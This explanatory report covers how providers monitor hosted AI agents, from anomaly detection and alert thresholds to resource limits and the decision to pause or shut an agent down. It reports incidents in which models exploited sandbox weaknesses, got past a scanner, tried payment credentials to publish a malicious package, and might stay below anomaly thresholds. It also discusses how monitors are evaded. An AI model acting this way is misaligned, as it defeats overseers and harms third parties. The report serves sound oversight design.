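Fixed permission rules are the simplest method. Before a tool call runs, software compares the tool, the recipient and the amount with a list of what the agent may do. Microsoft (2026) describes such a check in Copilot Studio, its service for building agents, where its security product Defender examines each tool call and allows or blocks it before it runs. Rules are quick, and a customer can understand why one was triggered. But they cover only what their author foresaw, and they allow the spreadsheet email.

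A provider can also compare a session with past behaviour. This needs no examples of attacks, only a record of normal sessions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a classical statistical technique called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each step receives a surprise score x, which is higher the less likely the step was on past evidence. The monitor keeps a running total S:

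Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total S passes a set limit. For example, with an allowance of 1 and a limit of 2.5, four steps that score 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.7 bring the total to 0.5, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6. No single step is remarkable, but the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth. An isolated oddity fades because a run of ordinary steps brings the total back to zero.

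This method's weakness is that it relies on past activity. A new customer has no history, and a firm that acquires a competitor will look anomalous for months. An error that lasts long enough will also look normal. By June, a payment to the forged account would match five months of history.

The third method gives the whole sequence of actions to a separate model, which assesses what the agent seems to be working towards. It can detect that the spreadsheet email does not fit the employee's instruction. It costs more than a rule because a second model has to process everything the first one did. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers for policy violations once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and using the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. The saving depends on the light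 check, since the stronger model never analyzes what the light check lets through.

A provider can find patterns that no single trace contains by comparing sessions that share something, such as a destination address, a credential or an identical memory entry. Suppose the invoice agents of ten unrelated firms all start sending files to the same new address in one week. In each firm's trace, the address looks like a new supplier's, but the ten traces together suggest an attack campaign. Only the provider can see this pattern, and the GTG-1002 case suggests that the wider view can add a lot. Shared patterns often have innocent causes, though. For example, an update to a popular accounting program may change the behaviour of hundreds of agents on the same morning.

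With every method, what an alert can achieve depends on when the check happens. Copilot Studio can block a call. For agents built with Foundry, its developer service, Microsoft documents near-real-time alerts, which may reach someone after the payment has gone through. Google's detectors also report in near-real time, and the process that collects their data can take up to a minute to start. Nearly all of Google's detectors look for signs of a conventional attack, such as malicious programs, stolen credentials or data copied out of a database, and none of those it lists would flag a well-formed payment to the wrong supplier. Google still labels the detectors as previews.

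### OpenAI's pause and its new monitor

OpenAI learned from internal use that checks on single actions reveal little about a long session. It had built a model to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

In one evaluation, the model competed in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit on GitHub, a public code platform. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off outside systems, and then publishing its entry. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already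 seen the method, and several later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from a test's servers. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model found a way past it. The model stated this aim openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A monitor that read the whole session would have had that statement as evidence, but the scanner examined only the content that passed through it.

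OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions as the session continues and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

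To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It published no detection rate, and the model may not have misbehaved again in every replay. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, reported no serious circumvention since. The same day, its responders linked the company's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not state in the post whether the new monitor covered the cyber tests in which that attack began, so the attack is not a direct test of the monitor.

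Two features of this design would need to change for customers' sessions. First, the severity ratings reflect a setting where everyone works for the same company. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, entered the same user's other machines without good reason, and tried but failed to enter colleagues' machines. On a shared commercial service, the equivalent could be an attempt to enter another customer's machines. Second, the alert goes to the user. That works for an honest employee, but in the GTG-1002 case the users were the attackers, so a hosted service would also have to alert its own staff.

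### How much do monitors catch?

Published detection rates vary widely, and most come from benchmarks or synthetic data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, a 2026 study of detectors for tool calls, collects several. One detector, which uses 16 trace features that an operator might log routinely, found up to 98% of silent failures. Another, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. A third, MindGuard, reached an average precision of 94–99% at detecting poisoned tools, but it needs the model's internal attention weights, which a provider that rents its model from another company will usually not have. The methods can't be ranked by these figures because the studies used different data and different measures.

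*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two methods for detecting agents that report success when they have failed. For example, an invoice agent might announce that all suppliers had been paid after the bank had rejected half the payments. One method was a simple statistical model based on word frequencies, and the other was a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its strongest configuration. Both were run on the same sessions. When each flagged the tenth of sessions it ranked most suspicious, the statistical model found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. When each flagged only the top twentieth, the statistical model found 51% and the judge 6%. Half of the statistical model's flags at the 10% level were false alarms. Each method also caught some cases that the other missed, and a weighted combination of the two ranked sessions better than the statistical model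 alone.

This result suggests that a large model is not always the better monitor. It does not transfer directly to break-ins or data theft, where the relevant clue may be the purpose of a sequence rather than its wording. For false reports, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* proposes another, more mechanical check, which requires every figure an agent asserts to trace back to a tool result it received.

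Developers test the monitors for their internal agents on synthetic attacks, transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful actions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds the published results insufficient. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

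The later filters matter because monitors flag far more transcripts than people review. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 internal transcripts a week (one to two in every thousand), and people review about 50 of those flagged (one in 2,000). AI agents often carry out a first review, so the other flagged transcripts may still be examined, but the monitor's detection rate alone overstates the chance that a person will learn of an attack. GovAI therefore wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the delay between an attack and its detection.

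Monitors can also be evaded. In March 2026, METR placed a staff member at Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the company's internal agent monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. No comparable outside test of how providers monitor customers' sessions has been published.

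### The privacy of customers' sessions

The methods that detect the most anomalies also require the provider to read the most session data. A bookkeeping session contains prices, bank details and perhaps an invoice from a clinic that reveals an employee's treatment. The customer agreed to a contract with the provider, but the employee and the suppliers did not. A store of complete traces is a target for thieves, and the provider may be tempted to use it for other purposes. Customers who know that a provider reads their sessions may keep sensitive work away from the agent or move to a provider that monitors less.

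Having software read the sessions reduces the intrusion, because people then see only the sessions that a monitor has flagged, which may be a very small share. Some intrusion remains. Under the GDPR, automated analysis of personal data is still processing and needs a legal basis. False alarms also intrude on privacy, so a more precise monitor protects customers as well as saving reviewers' time. If half of all flags are wrong, as in the false-success study, then half of the sessions that reviewers open belong to customers whose agents did not do what the monitor flagged.

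Providers can also limit how much data they keep. Google Cloud processes the data for its agent detectors in memory and stores nothing after analysis unless it finds an incident. A provider that does this has few records to search when it later learns of a new kind of misconduct. Anthropic could review its past tests only because it had kept the records. As a compromise, a provider can keep the content of messages and documents for a short period, and the tool, destination, time and size of each call for longer. It would then still have a record that the invoice agent emailed an odd address, but not the attached spreadsheet. Srikumar and Nguyen want their proposed trace format to settle such questions from the start, including who may see the data.

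The customer may also hold or control the logs. Microsoft lets a customer's security team trace its agents' activity through Defender, so people who already have a right to the data can do much of the review. This suits a bank with a security department better than a six-person firm. It doesn't work when the customer is the attacker, and the provider can't compare activity across customers unless they send some information back.

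The privacy objection is strongest against having people routinely read content and against storing it for a long time. It is much weaker against automated checks on where an agent connects, which credentials it uses and whether its log is intact, because these checks need little of what the customer wrote. A provider can run them on every session and have a model read the content only when a check or an outside complaint gives a reason to. This approach may miss some breaches made up entirely of permitted steps, such as the email to the criminal's address, because they can look too ordinary to prompt a closer review.

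## How are alert thresholds and resource limits set?

An alert is an anomaly that has crossed a threshold and goes to a reviewer or sets off an automatic control. A provider that lowers the threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. Because nearly all sessions are harmless, even a tiny error rate can produce enough false alerts to fill the reviewers' day.

### Why most alerts are false

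Suppose a provider runs 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. Each day the monitor raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

More generally, let p be the share of sessions that are harmful, d the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, and f the false positive rate. Then:

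Share of alerts that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The false positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful sessions, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. If its false positive rate fell by 90% instead, the share would rise to about 8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only one in about 111,000 harmless sessions.

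Statisticians call the neglect of p the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to systems that look for intruders in computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required false alarm rate may sometimes be too low to achieve.

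The figure of 10 harmful sessions is an assumption. A provider can't measure the true number directly, because it knows only about the sessions that its monitors and customers find. If harmful sessions were ten times rarer, fewer than one alert in a thousand would flag a harmful session.

### What a second check adds

A provider can pass every alert to a second, more expensive check. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. About 8 true and 10 false alerts remain, so a reviewer who opens one has a 45% chance of finding a harmful session. But the two checks together catch only 81% of harmful sessions, so the provider misses about one more a day than with the first check alone.

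This result holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. Both might flag year-end accounting, for example, because it involves large exports at odd hours. If the second check let through 20% of the first one's false alerts instead of 1%, reviewers would receive 200 false alerts along with the 8 true ones, and only about 4% of the alerts would be real.

Two checks can also miss the same harmful session. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during cyber tests. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. Monitors that relied on this reasoning treated the claim as true and would have missed the incident. A second monitor reading the same text might well have made the same mistake, but a simple check on network traffic would not have relied on the model's explanation.

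To look for further incidents, Anthropic ran a mechanical scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic's earlier review of about 141,000 runs had missed one of the four incidents. An AI agent had selected the runs that might have had internet access but overlooked a set of them. The missed incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

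### How many alerts can people review?

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the 1,009 daily alerts in the example require about 168 hours of work, or 21 people working full days. The 18 that remain after the second check take three hours. The number of available reviewers therefore limits how low a provider can set its threshold, however good the monitor is.

Overloaded reviewers also make worse decisions. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that analysts in corporate security centres face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% report burnout. Reviewing an agent's decisions can also require specialist knowledge. Someone who can recognise a stolen password may not know whether an agent had good grounds to reject a loan applicant.

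*READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, measures how the quality of human review affects the share of cases an agent can handle. The agent handles the cases in which it is reliable enough and sends the rest to a person. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%, and 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person. A provider that overestimates its reviewers will therefore leave too many cases to the agent.

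A threshold that works on an ordinary day may produce more alerts during an incident than staff can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace, the backlog would take about two years to clear. The company would presumably review faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists a similar danger when agents work together, which is that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. A provider can decide in advance which agents it will slow down or pause when the review queue reaches a given length.

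Providers can also save work by reviewing only some sessions. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the network security practice of logging only a fraction of data packets, such as one in every thousand. Random sampling works well for common faults, such as an agent misreading one invoice in fifty, but it is almost useless for rare ones. If the provider in the example ran its monitor on one session in a thousand, it would catch a harmful session about once every 111 days. Monitoring riskier uses more intensively avoids this problem if the provider knows which uses are riskier.

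A provider can also wait for a second alert about the same customer before calling a reviewer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly when intruders are rare, and ignoring signals, which makes the system useless. Suppose each of a provider's 33,000 customers runs 30 sessions a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day, but only about 15 customers would have two or more. However, a thief who needs only one session would trigger only one alert, and a slower thief would have more time before a reviewer is called.

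A low number of alerts can mean that agents behave well or that the threshold is too high. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal programming agents examined tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many came from staff testing the monitor, and no real session reached the highest alert level. These figures alone do not show how many harmful sessions fell below the threshold.

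A provider can estimate how many attacks its monitoring misses by planting synthetic attacks among real sessions and counting those that nobody catches. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* compares this with airport security in the United States, where authorities insert images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the report, has planted failures in real agent sessions to test automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo knows of no published test of the human reviewers who come after them. Such tests probably overstate real performance, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

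### Comparing sessions with one another

A provider can detect some attacks without making its checks on single sessions any more sensitive. Suppose that on average 2 sessions a day contact a given outside address, and one day 12 do. If contacts occur independently and at a constant average rate, their daily number X follows a Poisson distribution:

P(X ≥ 12) = 1 − (the sum of e⁻² 2ᵏ/k! for k from 0 to 11) ≈ 0.0000014

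About 1.4 days in a million would have 12 or more contacts by chance. A provider that applied this threshold to 1,000,000 such addresses would therefore expect one or two false alerts a day.

Real traffic is much less regular than the Poisson model assumes. One firm's bookkeeping agent may split a batch of invoices into 12 sessions that all open the same supplier portal, so those contacts are not independent. Traffic also varies over the month. If the average for an address rises to 8 contacts a day at the end of the month, a count of 12 or more occurs on about one such day in nine, even under the Poisson model.

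Bursts of contacts can greatly increase the number of false alerts. If daily contacts followed a geometric distribution with the same average of 2, the variance would be three times that of the Poisson model, and the probability of at least n contacts would be (2/3)ⁿ. For 12 contacts, that is about 0.8%, or once every 130 days for each address. With 1,000,000 addresses, the provider would receive nearly 8,000 false alerts a day. To bring the probability back to roughly 1.4 in a million, it would have to raise the threshold from 12 contacts to about 33, and it would then miss an attack that used 20 sessions.

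The provider can recover some of this sensitivity by counting customers instead of sessions, so that a batch of sessions from one firm counts once. It can also compare each month-end with earlier ones. Either way, it should fit the threshold to its own records, not to a textbook distribution.

Some monitoring systems can find a campaign by the common purpose of its sessions, even when those sessions share no address or other identifier. Anthropic describes a system called Clio that summarises conversations and groups similar ones to reveal patterns across many users. A companion system summarises interactions in stages and flags potential harms, including overtly harmful uses that its instructions do not precisely describe. These systems require software to read what customers wrote, whereas counting contacts does not.

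Attackers can avoid a provider's thresholds by spreading their work over several providers. If an attacker divides 12 sessions equally among four providers that each normally see 2 contacts a day, each will see about 5, and a count that high occurs by chance on one day in nineteen. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that the attackers in a breach of Mexican government systems and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, used OpenAI's models together with Claude. They also warn that agents may deliberately stay below anomaly thresholds. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which model providers, cloud platforms and other operators would pool their signals, and recommend that governments and agent companies begin by drawing up implementation plans. Pooling would also mean sharing data about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

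### Resource use as a warning

A session's use of computing, money or network traffic can also reveal a problem. Providers already record much of this for billing. The table lists six measures, with the bookkeeping agent as the example. Tokens are the short units of text that a language model reads and produces.

| Resource | What unusual use may indicate | Legitimate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | An agent stuck in a loop, or a thief using a stolen key | The firm has uploaded five years of contracts |
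| Running time | An agent trying to get round an obstacle | Year-end reconciliation |
| Spending | Purchases or rented machines that the task does not need | Several large invoices fall due together |
| Parallel agents | An attack on many targets, or agents that create helpers without limit | The agent has split a large batch |
| Outbound traffic | Theft of data, or scanning of outside systems | The firm is moving its archive to a new service |
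| New accounts | An agent preparing to act under another identity | A supplier requires registration on its portal |

These measures are easy to collect, and a provider can use them without reading a customer's documents, even when the customer encrypts its data. Their main weakness is that resource use is a poor indicator of purpose. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that OpenAI used around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and that they generated 130 billion tokens. That work would have triggered nearly every resource alert designed for office work. By contrast, the bookkeeping agent that emailed suppliers' bank details to a criminal needed only one export and one message.

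In Anthropic's test incidents, each run used a single copy of Claude, so a limit on parallel agents would have had no effect. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an eight-hour limit would have ended all of them early, though perhaps not before Claude did damage.

In the Mythos 5 incident, a developer's test run without the model's usual safeguards, the model tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When these attempts failed, it found a free email service and registered with PyPI. A spending limit would therefore not have stopped it, although an alert on the attempted payments could have revealed what it was doing.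 An alert on new accounts would have come before the model published the package, which 15 systems then installed.

Providers can set better alert thresholds by comparing each customer with its own past use or, if it is new, with similar customers. A single threshold for all customers would work badly because ten million tokens a day may be normal for a bank and extraordinary for a six-person firm.

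### Hard limits and alerts

A hard limit stops the agent or refuses the request when use reaches a set amount. An alert tells a person, and the agent continues until that person acts. Cloud computing customers often use both. An analysis relayed by InfoQ (2026) recommends that firms which give agents cloud credentials first block expensive types of machine altogether, which limits the financial damage an agent can do. It then recommends alerts for attempts to rent large machines, with budget warnings as a final backup. Speed matters because a thief with a stolen key to a model service can resell access immediately, without first setting up machines as a thief mining cryptocurrency must.

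People can take much longer to stop an agent than software takes to flag it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone ended the run. In that time, an agent renting machines at €300 an hour would spend €750. A hard limit of 20 small machines at €1 an hour each would cap its spending at €50 over the same period.

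But a hard limit can also stop legitimate work partway through. If a bookkeeping agent reaches its limit after paying 60 of 100 suppliers, someone has to sort out the remaining payments. The provider can reduce this risk by setting two levels, such as an alert at three times the customer's usual consumption and a stop at ten times. A customer that expects a heavy week can ask for a higher limit in advance.

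The software that enforces a limit must be outside the agent's control, because agents sometimes try to get around restrictions. It must also count usage across the whole task, not just one session. If each helper agent receives a new allowance of tokens, an agent can increase its total allowance by creating helpers. A provider can prevent this by making helpers draw on their parent's allowance.

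According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic unless someone permits it. Anthropic also says that outside organisations running cyber tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards should by default allow only one external connection, to the model itself. A customer's bookkeeping agent could hardly work with only that connection, because it has to reach the bank and the suppliers. It could work with a list of approved addresses, to which the customer adds each new supplier.

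Anthropic's new monitor for its own cyber tests combines a hard limit with an alert. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits a test, where ending a task by mistake does little harm.

### Proposals to monitor cloud computing

Many providers of hosted agents rent their machines from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which can also see unusual consumption. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* says that standard billing already lets these companies measure and control how much computing power each customer uses, and that they can cut it off at any time.

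American proposals have focused on identifying cloud companies' customers. "Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are. The Biden administration included a similar rule for cloud companies in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, to disrupt hackers who launch attacks from rented machines. According to The Record, the industry strongly opposed the rule, and Amazon helped lead a critical report. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) later recommended such a scheme for the computing power behind the most advanced AI models, an idea Microsoft had already proposed.

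The US Commerce Department published draft rules in January 2024 that would require cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names and internet addresses and report suspicious activity (Fortune, 2024). According to Lawfare, cloud companies would also have to tell the department when foreigners used their machines to train a large AI model, and the rules would cover companies that resell cloud services.

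These ideas have remained proposals. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (September 2025) described the American cloud market as unregulated and offered Congress sample legislation with a know-your-customer duty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such a requirement. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used advanced Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

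Even if Congress adopted these rules, they would do little to reveal misbehaving agents. They target foreign access to chips and large training runs, and an agent that breaks into a company may use far less computing power than a large training run. The cloud company's customer would often be the agent's provider rather than the person who gave the agent its instructions. Knowing the provider's name would help a victim trace an attack to the provider, but only the provider's records could identify the session.

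Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies that host models for their total volume of use. They acknowledge that this figure is coarse. It could show how fast AI use is growing, but it would not reveal a single harmful session.

Closer monitoring would raise legal problems. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, discusses encryption and contracts that limit cloud companies' access to customers' data, as well as the US Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A court might treat a cloud company as the government's agent if the company had no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. Billing and fraud detection are such purposes, so monitoring resource use for them is probably easier to defend than a duty to inspect content for the authorities.

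### Changing a threshold after an incident

After an incident, a provider needs to establish whether the monitor failed to raise an alert or people failed to act on one. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Clearer instructions on when to stop a run would have been more useful than a lower threshold, which would have given the same people more alerts to misjudge.

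Anthropic found a similar problem in its training. Its monitors had flagged some training environments as defective, for example because a model could cheat in them. Reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Providers can do the same for flags on agents' sessions by requiring reviewers to record a reason for each dismissal and having a second person check a sample of the dismissals.

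If the monitor was at fault, the provider can replay the incident against a revised version. Anthropic did so for its three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers in the automatic mode of its programming product would have blocked two of the three. A replay measures only detection, so the provider must also run the revised monitor on ordinary sessions to count the new false alerts. In the example with 1,000,000 sessions, a lower threshold might raise detection from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. This would catch one more harmful session every two days but add about 4,000 false alerts each day.

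A provider will sometimes have good reason to loosen an alert threshold, because reviewers who see hundreds of false alerts may start to ignore the true ones. But the people who ask for the change are often those whose work the alerts interrupt. False alerts affect them immediately, whereas a missed attack may harm a stranger. The person who approves a looser threshold should therefore come from outside the team that benefits from it, and should see the results of planted tests at both the old and the new threshold. Tightening a threshold needs less protection, so an on-call responder should be able to do it alone at any hour.

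The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flagged content. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting applied to the platforms through which about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on models. Finding the flagged exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts. The contractors were chatting with a model rather than using agents as customers, but a hosted agent service could make the same mistake. Blocking and recording need separate switches, so that a provider that stops blocking some activity can still see how much of it occurs.

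*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* lists weakening oversight of agents among the decisions whose effects could be severe or hard to reverse, and recommends that companies disclose which of these decisions they reserve for people. This matters at companies where agents already write most of the code, because a threshold may be a single number in a file that an agent can edit. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. A provider could also set an expiry date whenever it loosens a threshold, so that the old threshold returns unless someone approves the change again.

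## When should a provider pause or shut down an agent?

A provider that receives an alert can do several things short of shutting the agent down. The table lists seven steps from mildest to strongest, with the bookkeeping agent as the example.

| Step | What it protects | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | Whatever the agent has not reached yet, because a reviewer gains time | Urgent work; a single harmful payment still goes through |
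| Require approval for each action | Any system that the agent can change only through a tool call | Night work and large batches; busy staff may approve without reading |
| Withdraw one credential | The system behind it, such as the bank | Other sessions that use the same credential; the agent may look for another way in |
| Pause with state preserved | Everything the agent could still reach, and the evidence | Transactions in progress; logins that expire during the pause |
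| End the session | The same systems, with no risk that the session resumes by mistake | Half-finished work; files and memory that nobody has copied |
| Suspend the account | Everyone the customer's agents could reach, including through new sessions | All the customer's honest work, and perhaps its access to its own records |
| Stop every agent on the model | Everyone, if the fault is in the model | Every customer's work at once |

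The right step depends partly on the source of the problem. A forged invoice may affect only one session, but a stolen key affects every session that uses it. If the customer is the attacker, ending one session achieves little because the customer can open another.

Even a careful pause can leave a transaction half finished. Suppose the provider pauses an agent after the agent has told the bank to pay €4,000 but before the bank replies. The money still leaves the account, but when the session resumes, the agent finds no confirmation and may pay again. Programmers prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects a second request with the same reference. Without one, somebody has to check the bank statement before the agent continues.

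Ending a session can destroy evidence, because hosted sessions often run on temporary machines that the provider's software erases afterwards. The trace survives, but downloaded files and running programs may not. A provider that suspects a break-in should pause the session and copy the machine's contents before ending it. If data may still be leaving, the provider can cut the network connection first, which stops the loss and keeps the contents intact. The pause must also cover any helpers the agent has created and any tasks it has scheduled, or the work will continue.

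### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the probability that the session is harmful, L the loss it would cause while the provider waits for a review, and C the cost of a pause. Waiting costs pL on average, and pausing costs C whether or not the session is harmful. Pausing therefore pays when:

p > C / L

If waiting 30 minutes for a review could lead to a $200,000 loss and a pause costs $2,000, pausing costs less on average than waiting when the probability of the loss exceeds 1%. At 3%, waiting costs $6,000 on average, three times as much as pausing.

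L includes only losses that the pause would prevent, so data that a thief has already copied don't count. If the pause would prevent only half of the $200,000 loss, the threshold rises to 2%.

The decision also depends on how likely the alert is to be real. In the earlier example, less than 1% of the monitor's alerts were real, so under the rule a single alert would fall just short of justifying a pause. The second check raised the probability to 45%. At that level, waiting would cost about $90,000 on average, so the provider should pause immediately.

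The 1% threshold is for a provider that can only pause or do nothing. If a milder step costs C and prevents a share r of the loss, its total expected cost is C + p(1 − r)L. Suppose requiring approval for each action costs $300 in staff time and delay and prevents 80% of the loss, while a pause prevents all of it.

| Probability of harm | Wait | Require approval | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 | $340 | $2,000 |
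| 1% | $2,000 | $700 | $2,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $4,300 | $2,000 |

With these figures, approval is the cheapest choice between about 0.2% and 4.25%, and a pause is cheapest above that.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

Some harm, such as the publication of private medical records, cannot be undone and has no obvious price. A provider can list irreversible actions in advance, such as deleting the only copy of a file or publishing personal data, and require approval for each one, however low the probability of harm appears. This is more practical than assigning such harm a very large L, because the value chosen would be arbitrary and would determine the threshold. An L of $20 million, for example, would lower the threshold to 0.01%.

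The probability is often a guess as well, because a monitor's score is not necessarily a probability. Suppose two reviewers estimate it at 0.2% and 5%, and the provider has no reason to prefer either estimate. The average is 2.6%, so waiting costs $5,200 on average and the provider should pause, even though one estimate is far below the threshold. When L is much larger than C, such uncertainty tends to favour pausing. But a provider that gives every imaginable disaster a probability of a few percent would pause nearly everything. Records of how often similar alerts proved real are a better basis for the estimate than either reviewer's intuition.

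Pausing an agent costs much more when people depend on it. Suppose a medical practice uses a hosted agent to sort calls outside office hours, and a missed urgent call could do great harm. If a half-hour pause costs $150,000, the threshold in the example rises to 75%. The cost grows with every further hour, so the provider has to repeat the calculation during a long pause. The provider can reduce the cost by arranging a fallback in advance, such as people who take over the calls.

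In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. For those companies, a second agent built on the same model would not work as a backup if the provider had to stop every agent using that model.

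An attacker may also try to trigger a pause. If one suspicious line in an invoice stops the session, anyone who can email the firm an invoice can halt its payments. The provider can instead set aside the suspicious document and let the agent process the others.

### Who decides?

An automatic rule can act before a payment leaves, which no person can do reliably. It suits steps that are easy to reverse, such as holding one payment. A duty engineer can weigh an ambiguous case but needs minutes or hours. The customer often knows best whether a new bank account is genuine, but may be asleep or the attacker. The contract should therefore specify what happens if the customer doesn't answer.

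It is safer to let the duty engineer stop every agent on a model and have an executive decide afterward whether they stay stopped. Companies may want the executive to approve the stop first because it affects all customers, but the executive may be harder to reach than the engineer.

OpenAI adopted a similar default for its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that monitors training and tests in which models use tools. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity, so up to an hour may pass before a pause. If losses in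 the worked example accrued steadily, that hour would cost $400,000.

This default puts the burden of proof on those who want the agent to continue. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in late May decided not to halt the work or tell its superiors, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report. The new rule might have changed that decision, but only if the monitor had rated the activity as a likely violation.

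An incident on 20 September showed how such a rule can fail. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the training run did not stop automatically as expected. This left people unsure whether they should stop it, and they ended it by hand only hours later. Instructions for duty staff therefore need to cover a failed automatic stop, for example by requiring staff to end any run still active five minutes after it should have stopped.

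### Revenue and caution

A provider loses fees when it stops an agent, while much of the harm from letting it run may fall on outsiders. Suppose the provider expects to bear only a quarter of the $200,000 loss, through compensation and lost business. Its own threshold for pausing is then $2,000 / $50,000, or 4%. If the probability of the loss is between 1% and 4%, the provider can expect to save money by waiting, even though pausing would have a lower expected cost overall. Liability for harm to third parties would narrow this gap.

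A provider may also pause agents too readily if it is worried about its reputation and the customer bears most of the resulting losses.

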